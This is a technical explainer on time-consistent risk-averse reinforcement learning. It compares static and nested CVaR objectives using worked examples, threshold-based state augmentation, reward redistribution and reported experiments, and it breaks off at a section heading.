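# Time-consistent risk-averse reinforcement learning: whether trained agents optimise the risk objective they were given

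## Risk objectives and why an agent may abandon its plan

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour, in the standard form, to increase its average reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, because in some settings a good average does little for the people who suffer a bad outcome. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A patient might reasonably prefer a milder treatment with slightly worse typical results.

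One simple remedy is to keep the average as the objective and add a large penalty for disasters. Rigter objects that this makes the already hard task of reward design harder and obscures what the algorithm ends up optimising. For example, nobody can tell from a penalty of −1,000 for a crash how rare crashes have to be. With a risk measure, the designer specifies the degree of caution directly.

Replacing the average with a risk measure is a bigger change to the training objective than it looks, because the standard algorithms rely on a property that the average has and most risk measures lack. As a result, an agent can choose the best plan available, follow it for one step, and then find that it is no longer the best under the same measure.

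### Decision processes and dynamic programming

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on either the current state alone or the whole history.

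An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in that episode. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, often shrinks later rewards. Because every step involves chance, a policy produces a distribution of returns, so choosing a policy means choosing among distributions.

Ranking distributions by their average makes the problem far easier. Let V\*(s), the value function, stand for the best average return that the agent can obtain from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

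V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over possible next states. With a fixed deadline, dynamic programming solves the equation backwards. At the last step, the algorithm picks the best action in each state and records its value. One step earlier, it treats those values as rewards for arriving in each state and picks the best action again, and it repeats this back to the start. It therefore doesn't have to list complete plans, whose number grows very quickly with the length of the episode. When the probabilities are unknown, many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the same quantities from sampled experience.

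The backward pass is correct because of the tower property of expectations:

E[X] = E[ E[X | S] ]

By the tower property, one can average the return X by averaging it within each next state S and then averaging the results. Raising one of the inner averages can never lower the outer one, so the best action in a state is best whatever happens in the other states, and the agent can choose an action for each state separately. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the tower property fails for most risk measures when they are applied to the total return. They also note that, under the average, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises, whereas under the measures defined next there may be no such policy.

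### Quantiles, CVaR and coherence

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number. Outcomes here are rewards, so higher is better; much of the literature counts costs, with the signs reversed. Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile. Hau and colleagues define it at risk level α as

VaR_α[X] = sup { z : P(X < z) ≤ α },

the highest mark z that the return undershoots with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. A smaller α is more cautious, and α = 1 gives back the ordinary average.

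Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) compare these measures in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, using the choice of insurance for a car worth $10,000. The figures are in dollars.

| Choice | Without an accident (92%) | After a minor one (7.5%) | After a major one (0.5%) | Mean | VaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | −2,500 | −10,000 | −238 | −2,500 | −3,250 |
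| High deductible | −112 | −2,112 | −2,112 | −272 | −2,112 | −2,112 |
| Low deductible | −322 | −422 | −422 | −330 | −422 | −422 |

Going without insurance is the best choice by the mean and the worst by either tail measure. If the car is so expensive that a major accident costs $1,000,000, VaR for the uninsured driver stays at −2,500, because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile, while CVaR falls to −102,250. This sensitivity makes CVaR estimates depend heavily on a few rare, extreme samples. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can change CVaR by an arbitrary amount, whereas VaR is robust to such contamination.

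Two formulas for CVaR matter for the algorithms. The threshold formula is

CVaR_α[X] = sup over z of ( z − (1/α) E[(z − X)₊] ),

where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. One picks a threshold z, takes credit for it in full, and then subtracts the average shortfall below it, magnified by 1/α. The α-quantile is a best choice of z, so a program that maximises over z finds VaR as a by-product. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built their portfolio method on that coincidence.

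The reweighting formula reaches the same number by another road:

CVaR_α[X] = min { Σ ξᵢxᵢ : ξᵢ ≥ 0, Σ ξᵢ = 1, ξᵢ ≤ qᵢ/α }

Here xᵢ are the possible returns and qᵢ their true probabilities. CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary could produce by replacing these probabilities with others, ξᵢ, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 1 the adversary cannot change the probabilities. When α is close enough to zero, the adversary can assign all the probability to the worst outcome.

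Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give an example with three equally likely returns, 10, 5 and 2, and α = 1/2. The adversary can raise each probability from 1/3 to at most 2/3, so its worst choice is to put 2/3 on the return of 2 and 1/3 on the return of 5, which gives a CVaR of 3. The threshold formula gives the same result at z = 5, where the average shortfall is 1 and 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. A popular shorthand for CVaR, "the mean of all returns at or below VaR", is safe only for continuous distributions. Here it would give 3.5, because the returns 2 and 5 have a combined probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

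CVaR is also coherent, meaning it satisfies four conditions: better outcomes in every case never lower the score, a sure bonus raises the score by the same amount, scaling all returns by a positive factor scales the score by that factor, and the score of combined returns is never lower than the sum of their separate scores. VaR fails the last condition. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* shows that CVaR is coherent even for distributions with discrete jumps.

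### The two-state example

The simplest way to use CVaR in a decision process is to apply it once, at the start, to the whole return. This is the static risk objective. Hau and colleagues constructed a very small problem that shows the trouble it causes.

The agent starts in state s1 or state s2, each with probability 0.5. In s1 it chooses between action a1, which gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and action a2, which always gives 0. In s2 it has no choice and receives 10. The episode then ends, so the agent only has to plan what to do in s1.

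Suppose that the designer wants the highest CVaR at α = 0.7, a mild degree of caution. Before the agent knows its state, the plan "take a1" yields −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst 70% of episodes are all the losing ones and all those in s2:

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10) / 0.7 = −7.14

The plan "take a2" yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its worst 70% contains all the zeros and two fifths of the tens:

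(0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.7 = 2.86

So the agent plans a2. Now it arrives in s1 and applies the same measure, at the same level, to what lies ahead. The worst 70% of outcomes under a1 now consists of the whole 40% chance of losing and half of the 60% chance of winning:

(0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 = 14.3

Action a2 still scores 0. The agent drops its plan and gambles.

| | Mean at the start | CVaR at the start | CVaR on reaching s1 | CVaR on reaching s2 |
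|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a1 | 25 | −7.14 | 14.3 | 10 |
| Plan a2 | 5 | 2.86 | 0 | 10 |

Between the start and s1, the group of episodes that makes up "the worst 70%" changes. The agent's degree of caution stays the same, and it knew every probability from the outset, including that it would be in s1 half the time. Seen from the start, the worst 70% includes the modest payments in s2 and none of the wins under a1, so the wins do not count. Once the agent is in s1, the s2 episodes are no longer part of the comparison, and the worst 70% has to include some of the wins.

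In the row for plan a1, the plan scores 14.3 if the agent lands in s1 and 10 if it lands in s2. It looks acceptable in both of the only two possible states, yet beforehand it scores −7.14. No weighted average of 14.3 and 10 can be negative, so no version of the tower property, even with altered weights on the states, could recover the starting value from these two scores. The tower property does hold for the mean. Plan a1 averages 40 in s1 and 10 in s2, and the two states are equally likely, so its mean beforehand is 25.

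Whether the agent reverses its plan also depends on the risk level α, even in the same environment. In s1, the gamble scores above zero only when α exceeds 0.6. At the start, plan a1, which includes the gamble, scores higher than plan a2 only when α exceeds 7/9, about 0.78. Between those levels, the agent plans to decline the gamble but accepts it in s1. It declines both times below 0.6 and accepts both times above 0.78. Hau and colleagues used the example for a different purpose at α = 0.5, where no reversal occurs.

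The later evaluation can also favour the safer action. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses up or down twice and judges its options by CVaR, here the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. Expressed as rewards, the best initial plan is up and then down, with a CVaR of 0.7 against 0 for going up twice. But if the agent reaches one particular state after the first move, going down has a CVaR of −2 and going up has a CVaR of 0, so it switches to going up. At the start, the loss of 2 has a 1% chance, so it makes up only a tenth of the worst 10% of outcomes, and the rest are gains. Once the agent is in that state, the loss is likely enough to make up all of the worst 10%.

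### Time consistency

Time consistency is the condition that rules such reversals out. If one plan will be judged at least as good as another at every later point, and the two are equal until then, a time-consistent evaluation judges it at least as good now. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state the condition formally for costs. For two streams of rewards Z and W, with ρ_h for the evaluation made at step h, it becomes:

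if Z_h = W_h and ρ_{h+1}(Z_{h+1}, …, Z_H) ≥ ρ_{h+1}(W_{h+1}, …, W_H), then ρ_h(Z_h, …, Z_H) ≥ ρ_h(W_h, …, W_H)

The middle inequality must hold in every state the agent might reach at step h + 1. The two-state example breaks the condition because plan a1 is better than plan a2 in s1 and equal to it in s2, but worse at the start.

The problem can also arise without a tie like the one in s2, as a driving-test example from Petrik and Ghavamzadeh shows. A driver can buy plain insurance at a sure cost of $9, or take a safety exam and accept a custom policy. After a pass, which has probability 1/2, the custom policy pays +5 with probability 2/3 and −20 otherwise. After a fail, it pays −5 with probability 2/3 and −10 otherwise. Before the exam, the custom policy scores −10 at α = 2/3, so the driver buys the plain one at −9. But the custom policy would score −7.5 after either result, so the driver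 has turned down an offer that would be strictly better in both cases.

This is the principle behind the Bellman equation, applied to how plans are evaluated. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) presents its general definition of time consistency as essentially a formalisation of Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal. A failure of time consistency matters when designing an algorithm because a backward pass discards, in each state, every action that looks inferior from there. In the two-state example, it would discard a2 in s1 and so lose the plan that is best when judged from the start.

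Some papers define time consistency through policies instead of evaluations. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) requires that a policy that is optimal from some moment on remain optimal from every later moment on. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ under the measure that scores a plan by its worst possible outcome. If the payment in s2 is changed to −100, both plans score −100 at the start, so both are optimal, including the one that gambles in s1. When the agent reaches s1, the gamble scores −50 against 0, and the agent rejects it. The worst-case measure satisfies the condition on evaluations, yet one of its optimal policies does not stay optimal. Shapiro and Li trace failures of this kind to conditional measures that are not strictly monotone, meaning that an improvement in one state can leave the overall score unchanged.

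CVaR at the start is one number for one distribution, so its definition does not settle what applying "the same standard" means at step two. The natural choice is to apply the same measure at the same level to the reward still to come. (Reward already received makes no difference, since it adds the same constant to every option.) *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies this practice as a possible source of time-inconsistent evaluations. Other choices are possible. For example, an agent that lowered its level to 0.5 on reaching s1 would score the gamble at −20 and keep to its plan.

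*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 theorem by Godin showing that, under technical conditions, the static CVaR objective is time consistent with respect to a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time. The paper adds that deriving the right sequence of levels is not trivial. Shapiro and Li go further by constructing, for a given policy, later measures under which that policy is time consistent, provided that no other policy is uniformly better.

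The statement "CVaR is time-inconsistent" is therefore imprecise. The conflict is between CVaR at the start and CVaR at a fixed level afterwards. The imprecision does little harm in practice, because a designer who writes "α = 0.7" most likely means a fixed level, and because a measure constructed afterwards to justify a given policy gives no independent reason to follow it. Still, a claim of inconsistency is incomplete unless it specifies the risk measure used for later evaluation.

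When an agent's later evaluation conflicts with its first plan, designers have several options. They can keep the static objective and hold the agent to its first plan, which is then called a precommitted policy. They can apply the risk measure afresh at every step, which gives a nested risk objective. Or they can use only measures that never produce the conflict, such as the entropic risk measure, a certainty equivalent based on exponential utility. Whether the first plan or the later evaluation should take priority depends on values as much as on mathematics.

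### What the designer wrote, what the algorithm solved, what the agent does

Whichever response a designer picks, three things can differ. The specified objective is the risk objective the designer wrote down. The solved objective is the one, if any, for which the algorithm's final policy is optimal. The realised risk is the specified risk measure computed on the returns that the learned policy produces.

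In the two-state example, let the specified objective be CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.7. The optimal policy takes a2 and scores 2.86. Suppose that a programmer instead re-applies the same measure in each state. The trained agent then takes a1, which scores −7.14 on the specified objective. The code uses the right measure at the right level, and training may have converged, but the policy is optimal for other objectives. It maximises the average return, with 25 against 5 for a2, and it maximises static CVaR at every level above 7/9. An observer who sees only the choice of a1 cannot tell which of these objectives the agent is optimising, but all of them are less cautious than the specified one.

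Realised risk can get worse even when the solved objective matches the specified one. Suppose an agent has correctly learned a2 but is then deployed where it starts in s1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its worst 70% of episodes all return 0, so its realised risk falls from 2.86 to 0. Had it learned to gamble, it would have scored 10. The change in starting probability alone makes the cautious rule, which was optimal in training, suboptimal by the designer's own measure.

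## Keeping the risk of the total return as the objective

When a backward pass discards part of the best plan, as in the two-state example, defenders of the static objective attribute the failure to the planner rather than the objective. They argue that a patient lives with the whole course of a treatment, and that a regulator who limits the worst 5% of outcomes means the outcomes of complete episodes. They conclude that the designer should keep CVaR of the whole return and look for an algorithm that can maximise it. The resulting policy is precommitted, and defenders accept that it may no longer look optimal when it is evaluated later.

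Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the example of a driverless car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small probability of collision. They argue that static CVaR measures the tail of the total return directly, which is closer to how people understand risk in practice. A nested objective need not match any tail of the total return, and they say it often makes the agent overly conservative. The static objective is also easy to audit, because anyone can run the policy for 10,000 episodes, sort the returns and average the worst fraction without knowing how the agent works.

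### Why the current state is not enough

Under static CVaR, the agent may need to know how much reward it has already collected as well as its current state. This is because the threshold formula penalises an episode only for the amount by which its total return falls short of a threshold z.

Suppose z = 10 and, in a variation on the two-state example, episodes can reach s1 with different amounts already collected. An agent that arrives with nothing has a shortfall of 10 if it takes a2. If it gambles, it ends at −50 with probability 0.4, for an average shortfall of 0.4 × 60 = 24, so it should take a2. An agent that arrives having lost 40 has a shortfall of 50 if it takes a2. If it gambles, it ends at −90 with probability 0.4 and at 60 otherwise, for an average shortfall of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it should gamble. A policy that depends only on the state must choose the same action in both cases.

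In principle, the best policy could depend on the whole history of the episode, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly with episode length. For CVaR, though, it is enough to track one number from the history, the running reward.

### Fix a threshold, plan, then search

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, used this fact to turn the problem into an ordinary decision process with a larger state. ("Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR.) They worked with costs. For rewards, their starting point is the threshold formula with the choice of policy π moved inside:

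max over π of CVaR_α[X] = max over z of ( z − (1/α) · min over π of E[(z − X)₊] )

The move is legitimate because both steps are maximisations, and their order makes no difference. For any fixed z, the inner problem asks for the smallest *average* shortfall, and averages obey the tower property. The shortfall depends on the total return, however, so the state has to include the remaining threshold b, which is z minus the reward collected so far. This is state augmentation. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write out the version with a fixed deadline T and no discounting. With W for the smallest expected shortfall, it amounts to

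W_T(s, b) = b₊

W_t(s, b) = min over a of E[ W_{t+1}(s′, b − r) ]

The algorithm runs this backwards for every state and every b, then picks the z that maximises z − W₀(z)/α, where W₀(z) is the smallest expected shortfall at the start. When the agent acts, it starts with b = z, subtracts each reward from b as it arrives, and takes the minimising action for its current pair (s, b). With discounting, the update becomes b′ = (b − r)/γ. Ni and Lai point out that randomising cannot reduce the minimum, so a deterministic policy on the larger state is enough.

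In the two-state example, nothing arrives before the choice, so b = z in s1. Action a1 has an expected shortfall of 0.4(z + 50)₊ + 0.6(z − 100)₊, action a2 has z₊, and state s2 has (z − 10)₊. Some values:

| z | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 | s2 | Average, better action in s1 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.7 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.86 | 3.75 |
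| 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | −30 | −7.14 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 75 | −50 | −7.14 | 6.25 |

At α = 0.5 the best score is 0. Every threshold from 0 to 10 attains it, and a2 is the better action in s1 at all of them. Plan a1 would have scored −14. At α = 0.7 the search returns 2.86 with a2, matching the direct calculation in the first section. The agent now keeps its plan because it does not recompute CVaR in s1, which had made the gamble look attractive. Instead, it arrives with a remaining threshold of 10 and takes a2, which has a shortfall of 10, compared with 24 for a1.

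The shortfall columns do not involve α. One backward pass therefore serves every risk level, and only the final search changes.

That search has to cover the whole range of thresholds. At α = 0.8, the score has one peak of 3.75 at z = 10, where the agent plays safe, and a higher peak of 6.25 at z = 100, where it gambles. The score drops below zero between the two peaks, so a program that starts at z = 10 and changes z in small steps to raise the score would stay at the lower peak.

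### Beyond CVaR

CVaR at a single risk level is a crude description of an attitude to risk, because it weights all outcomes in the worst fraction equally and ignores the rest. A spectral risk measure can reduce the weight gradually. It averages the quantiles of the return, using weights φ(u) that integrate to 1 and never increase from the worst outcome to the best. Equivalently, it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. A simple example is half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2.

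Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, maximise static spectral measures. Where CVaR needs one threshold, a mixture needs one for every level in it, and together they define a concave function h that converts total returns into scores. For the half-and-half mixture with threshold q,

h(x) = 0.5x + 0.5( q − 5(q − x)₊ ),

so an extra unit of reward is worth 3 below q and 0.5 above it. With h fixed, the inner problem is again an average. One remaining threshold no longer summarises the history when h has several kinks, so Moghimi and Ku add two numbers to the state: the discounted reward so far and the discount factor accumulated so far.

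Searching over all combinations of thresholds would take too much computation, so Moghimi and Ku's algorithm alternates between two steps. Given h, it looks for the best policy, and then it takes new thresholds from the quantiles of that policy's returns. The algorithm belongs to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next and that it is a lower bound on the best achievable value. They do not prove that the procedure reaches the best policy, and the two-state example shows how it can fail. At α = 0.8, starting from plan a2 gives a 0.8-quantile of 10. The best action at z = 10 is a2, so the alternation stops at 3.75. Starting from a1 gives a quantile of 100, and the alternation stays at 6.25.

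*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) puts these methods into a general framework, in which the running total is called the "stock". At every step, the stock plus the return still to come equals the original total outcome, up to a known discount factor, so the agent can judge the whole episode from any step. Dynamic programming then needs the objective to satisfy two conditions. *Indifference to mixtures* means that if every distribution in a lottery is replaced by one that is at least as good, the new lottery is at least as good as the old one. *Indifference to scaling* means that multiplying all outcomes by γ leaves preferences unchanged.

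CVaR on its own does not meet the first condition, as the reversal in the two-state example shows. The expected shortfall below a fixed threshold meets both conditions, so the threshold has to stay fixed during planning.

The same device works for any optimised certainty equivalent, a family of measures of the form

OCE_f(X) = max over c of ( −c + E[f(c + X)] )

for a utility function f. Choosing f(x) = min(x, 0)/α gives CVaR, with c = −z. Choosing f(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β gives the entropic risk measure. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, build their survey of the field around this family because it includes both. The exponential utility is not indifferent to scaling, however, so the framework with a constant discount factor does not cover it directly. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, remove the scaling condition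 for problems with a known deadline. Their policy may depend on the time step, and they measure everything in start-of-episode units. They prove that backward induction is then optimal for any starting stock, even when the discount rate changes over time, and they find the best starting stock by grid search.

None of these methods specifies the agent's attitude to risk halfway through an episode. Bäuerle and Ott showed that suitable risk measures for later steps exist for CVaR, and Moghimi and Ku compute them for spectral measures from the learned distributions. For plan a2 at α = 0.7, their formula gives level 1 in s1 and level 0.4 in s2. With matching weights on the two states, these levels reproduce the starting value of 2.86. But level 1 is the plain average, which in s1 is 40 for the gamble and 0 for a2. The levels therefore account for the policy's value without making its action optimal.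 Moghimi and Ku use them only for explanation, because Hau and colleagues had shown that choosing actions by such a decomposition is unreliable.

### What the extra number costs

The remaining threshold is continuous, even when the original problem has only a few states. The standard remedy is to divide it into a grid. The main experiment of Muni and colleagues uses a map with 20 cells and four actions. A table for the average return would need 80 entries, and adding a grid of 5,000 thresholds raises that to 400,000.

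A second drawback is that the agent's risk aversion depends on how much it has already collected. Once it has collected so much that even the worst possible continuation keeps it above the threshold, every action has a shortfall of zero. In s1 this happens when b is −50 or lower. The gamble then returns 40 on average and a2 returns nothing, but the objective ranks them equally. Muni and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They also prove that an agent so far behind that no continuation can reach the threshold is risk-neutral and maximises the average return. A policy described as risk-averse can therefore be cautious mainly between these two extremes.

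Discounting shrinks the range of totals an episode can still reach. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 10 in size, everything after step 50 can change the total by at most about 0.5. If the total is already above the episode's threshold by more than that, nothing the agent does afterwards can affect the episode's CVaR score. Moghimi and colleagues show that a smooth utility, which has no kink, instead becomes risk-neutral in the long run under regularity assumptions. They use this to approximate an infinite-horizon problem by one in which the agent follows its risk preferences up to a planning horizon and then maximises expected return, and they bound the resulting loss.

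Static CVaR assigns no value to improvements above the quantile, so an agent that wastes reward there is still optimal for the specified objective. Because this indifference comes from the objective and not the algorithm, a designer who dislikes it has to change the objective, for example by giving the mean some weight. The half-and-half mixture does this, so reward above the quantile still counts.

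A further difficulty arises when the agent has to learn from experience. In Bäuerle and Ott's larger decision process, the reward is zero at every step until the end, when the agent pays the final shortfall. A learner then has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. With an infinite horizon the end never comes, and the recursion is just

W(s, b) = min over a of γ E[ W(s′, (b − r)/γ) ].

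Setting W to zero everywhere solves this equation, and Muni and colleagues prove that this is the only bounded solution. A programmer who initialises the table with zeros, a common default, would see no change after the first update and conclude that the program had converged. The correct solution is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as b does. The usual convergence guarantee holds only within a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network in that class.

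### Paying the shortfall in instalments

Muni and colleagues fix both learning problems with a small piece of algebra. Instead of charging the whole shortfall at the end, they pay the agent at every step for the change in what its shortfall would be if the episode stopped there:

r̃ = b₊ − (b − r)₊

The discounted rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. For a fixed z, the starting shortfall is constant, so the same policies remain optimal.

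In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0. The discounted return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The new payments are 0, −1 and 1, whose discounted sum is also −0.25, the shortfall with its sign reversed. The first payment is 0 because the agent was not below the threshold. The second is −1 rather than −3 because what the agent had already collected offsets the rest of the loss. Under the original scheme, the agent would have received zero at all three steps.

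The new value function never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. Each update shrinks the distance between any two bounded value functions by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to the correct value function from any bounded starting table, such as all zeros. The remaining threshold only needs to range between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), because the value is constant beyond those limits.

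The accompanying Q-learning algorithm learns from sampled moves without knowing the transition probabilities. Because b changes by simple arithmetic, the algorithm can calculate after a single move how b would have changed from every other starting threshold, so it updates all 5,000 grid points at once.

Muni and colleagues tested both the planning and the learning version on a simulated robot that crosses a 4 × 5 map. Each step carries a penalty of 1, crater cells carry a penalty of 10, and the robot fails to move as intended with probability 0.25. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds, trained the learner for 75,000 episodes and evaluated every policy on 10,000. At small α, both versions achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered craters less often as the policies became more cautious. The learner closely matched the planner except at α between 0.5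 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer detour and the learned results varied more between seeds.

These results show that the method works on a small problem, but not how much the redistribution helps, because the comparison is with a risk-neutral policy rather than Bäuerle and Ott's original scheme.

### Which guarantees survive approximation

Most of the theory holds on a grid. For rewards that are never positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, Muni and colleagues get a lower estimate of the best CVaR by always rounding against the agent and an upper estimate by always rounding in its favour. The policy found by rounding against the agent has a true CVaR between the lower estimate and the optimum. If the model is correct, its evaluation gap (the value the algorithm reports minus the realised risk) is therefore never positive. Q-learning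 converges to the grid solution with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate.

The size of the possible error is another matter. With grid spacing Δ, each estimate can be off by up to

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

In the crater experiment, 5,000 thresholds cover a range of 220, so Δ is about 0.044 and the bound is roughly 0.4/α. That is 4 at α = 0.1 and 40 at α = 0.01, on a problem where no discounted return can fall below −100. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most cautious agents, although in practice the two estimates converged as Muni and colleagues refined the grid.

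The same factor appears when rewards are learned. Ni and Lai study an agent that learns its rewards from human judgements instead of observing numerical ones. Each judgement compares one episode with a fixed reference, and an adversary may flip up to C of the answers over K episodes. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, they bound its cumulative loss in CVaR by the sum of a term that grows with √(K/α) and one that grows with C/α. At α = 0.05, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as it is for the average return, and the second is 20 times as large. The agent also uses the *estimated* rewards to update its remaining threshold, so a corrupted estimate can make it misjudge how much reward it has already collected.

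The convergence theorem of Muni and colleagues does not apply to neural networks, which they leave to future work. Moghimi and Ku used networks in a simulated trading task and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation to which they added wind. The table gives average scores over several training runs.

| Training objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at α = 0.2 | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR at α = 0.2 |
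|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.44 | 23.3 | −12.3 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In the trading task, more cautious training improves the tail of the return distribution but lowers the mean, as it should. In Lunar Lander the order is reversed, and the agent trained on CVaR at α = 0.2 has the worst result of the four on that measure. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which have standard deviations of 12 to 21 points on the same measure, so the ranking may be noise. But the experiment provides no evidence that training on the specified objective reduced the realised risk.

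Moghimi and Ku suggest several causes, including approximation error and the randomness of the environment. They stress "blindness to success", a known problem in which a learner that counts only the worst episodes learns nothing from the good ones. This is the training-time counterpart of indifference above the threshold, and giving the mean half the weight addresses both problems. The mixture had the highest average of the four objectives in the table on both lander measures, even though it was not trained to maximise one of them, pure CVaR. An ordinary risk-neutral learner without the added state had a slightly higher mean (32.7) but a much worse CVaR at α = 0.2 (−24.8).

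## Applying the risk measure at every step

In the two-state example, an agent that reaches s1 knows everything it knew at the start and also where it has landed. If it now prefers the gamble, supporters of nested objectives argue, a plan that forbids the gamble relies on an outdated evaluation. They conclude that the designer should avoid an objective that the agent will reject partway through an episode, and should instead build the episode's risk from one-step evaluations that the agent will still accept when it reaches each step.

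In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) interpret these evaluations financially. In terms of rewards, the value at step t is the guaranteed amount that the agent would accept at that moment in place of all remaining rewards. A trader has to quote such prices every day using that day's information, so she may care more about consistent prices than about how the year's total looks in hindsight. In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, Yu and Shen (2023) criticise static measures, citing a portfolio problem in which one makes a risk-averse investor behave risk-neutrally at intermediate stages. An agent that maximises static CVaR can do the same once it is far enough from its threshold.

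### From time consistency to a nested formula

Time consistency almost determines the form of such an objective. Ruszczyński proved this in 2010, and Coache and colleagues restate his theorem. Besides time consistency, the theorem assumes that better rewards never lower the value, that the current reward is added to the value unchanged, and that a sequence of zero rewards has a value of zero.

The argument is short. Take a stream of rewards Z_h, …, Z_H and let v be its value at step h + 1, which depends on the state the agent reaches. Compare it with a second stream that pays Z_h now, v at the next step and nothing afterwards. At step h + 1, the second stream is worth v plus the value of a stream of zeros, so the two streams tie in every state. They also pay the same at step h. Time consistency, applied once in each direction, then makes them equal in value at step h. The agent can therefore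 replace the whole future by a single payment v. Writing σ_h for the measure that evaluates one payment one step ahead, and repeating the replacement, gives

ρ₁(Z₁, …, Z_H) = Z₁ + σ₁( Z₂ + σ₂( Z₃ + … + σ_{H−1}(Z_H) … ) ).

Conversely, any nesting of one-step measures that never penalise an improvement is time consistent. If every σ is the ordinary average, the formula reduces to the tower property. The theorem does not specify σ, so the designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be at each step, usually by choosing CVaR at a fixed level or a mixture of CVaR and the mean.

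### The risk-averse Bellman equation

Dynamic programming needs one more restriction, namely that the one-step measure depends on the past only through the current state. Nested measures with this property are called Markov risk measures. With discounting, and with rewards that may be random, the optimal value satisfies

V\*(s) = max over a of σ[ r + γV\*(s′) | s, a ],

and for nested CVaR, σ is CVaR_α. As Ruszczyński and Zhang explain, a finite-horizon problem of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time step. The agent no longer has to track its running reward, which removes the large grid of thresholds that static CVaR needs.

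With an infinite horizon, the equation can be solved by repeated updates because each update brings any two value functions closer together. Suppose that V and W differ by at most d in every state, so V never exceeds W + d and W never exceeds V + d. If the risk measure never scores better outcomes lower, and adding a constant to every outcome raises the score by that constant, then the scores of V and W also differ by at most d. Discounting shrinks this difference to at most γd, and taking the best action cannot enlarge it. The update is therefore a contraction with factor γ at every risk level. Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin note in *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policy is optimal even among policies that may use the whole history.

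Their version allows randomised actions, which can help under some nested measures. Under CVaR at a single level, tossing a coin between two actions never beats the better of the two, because CVaR is the maximum of a score over thresholds, and at each threshold the mixture's score is the average of the two actions' scores. Cheng and colleagues consider an agent that judges each choice by the least favourable of several risk measures. A mixture can then do tolerably well on all the measures when each pure action does badly on one of them.

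### What the nested value measures

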